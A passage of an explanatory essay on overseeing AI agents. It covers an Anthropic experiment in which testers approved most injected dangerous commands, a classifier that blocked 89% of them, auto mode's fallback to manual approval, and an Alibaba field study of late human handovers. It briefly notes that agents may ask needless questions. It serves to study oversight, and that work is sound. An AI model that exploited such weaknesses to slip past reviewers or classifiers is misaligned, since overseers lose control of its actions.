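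People may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. An organisation therefore has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can count false alarms.

### How carefully do people approve actions?

Real reviewers may be much worse than Turan's from the start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

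The decline resembles the one Turan assumed, but Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If real reviewers catch 17% at best, reducing the number of requests to avoid fatigue will not make approval a reliable safeguard. But the testers may have been less careful than usual, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people.

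Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a human check of everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so the comparison covers misses but not false alarms.

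In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when asked about something they have views on. Asking a person to approve a plan once may get more useful scrutiny than asking them to approve 50 individual commands. The commands still need to be checked, because an agent can carry out a good plan in a dangerous way.

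Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, has its own threshold for involving the user. When a classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to manual approvals. A run of blocks is better evidence of trouble than a single block, so the threshold works like the waiting time before an airspeed alert.

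### What experienced users do

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

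This seems to contradict the rule of thumb, which would send more alerts to a skilled operator. But these users may be watching the work and ready to stop it when something looks wrong, like the expert in the operator model who is already watching. If so, they learn little from a request to approve each command. Some may instead have tired of the requests. The rise in interruptions supports the first explanation, but the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group.

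On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval accounted for 11%. This pattern is consistent with the agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic notes that it may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask important ones.

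A user's understanding of the task matters as well as their experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated how well each user understood the task. The agent took about 5 actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. A precise instruction can remove the need for many of the questions an agent would otherwise ask.

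Experts also recovered better from problems. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of those with experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The analysis compared similar kinds of work, but the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the results, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

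Asking "May I run this command?" is of little use if the user is a novice who can't judge the command. The agent may instead need to ask what the user wants and explain the consequences of each choice, so that the user can answer.

### When help comes too late

A field experiment at Alibaba shows how much the timing of a handover can matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on the company's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while the others handled all their chats themselves. The agent's chats could pass to a worker if a monitoring algorithm escalated them or the worker decided to take over.

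For the standard enquiries, using the agent made chats 17% shorter on average and had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then matched each of the 11,069 chats the agent had handled with a similar one handled entirely by a person.

| Reason for the handover | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating |
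|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | 19% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm found that the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | 65% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

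When the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, human help left customers as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat, although the chat took longer. Help was much less effective once the algorithm had detected frustration. These handovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. The researchers suggest that workers made less effort because they saw little chance of rescuing these conversations.

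Workers who took over on their own judgment usually did so earlier and got better results. This suggests the algorithm's threshold for frustration was too high. By the time the evidence of anger was strong, it was too late to do much about it, as with a late collision warning.

However, only the choice of workers was random. Chats that end in frustration may involve more difficult customers or problems. Matching cannot fully correct for this, because nobody knows which customers in the comparison group would have become frustrated with an AI agent. Some of the apparent harm from late handovers may therefore come from the difficulty of these chats.

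Chats that the agent finished without handing over to a person had much lower ratings, even though customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated. An alert for frustration might have missed these cases, because customers can be dissatisfied without showing it during the chat.

When workers supervised the agent, their other chats became slightly shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Earlier handovers would use up some of this attention. Alibaba could measure the net effect of earlier handovers by lowering the frustration threshold in a random sample of chats and comparing ratings and working time across all the chats those workers handled.
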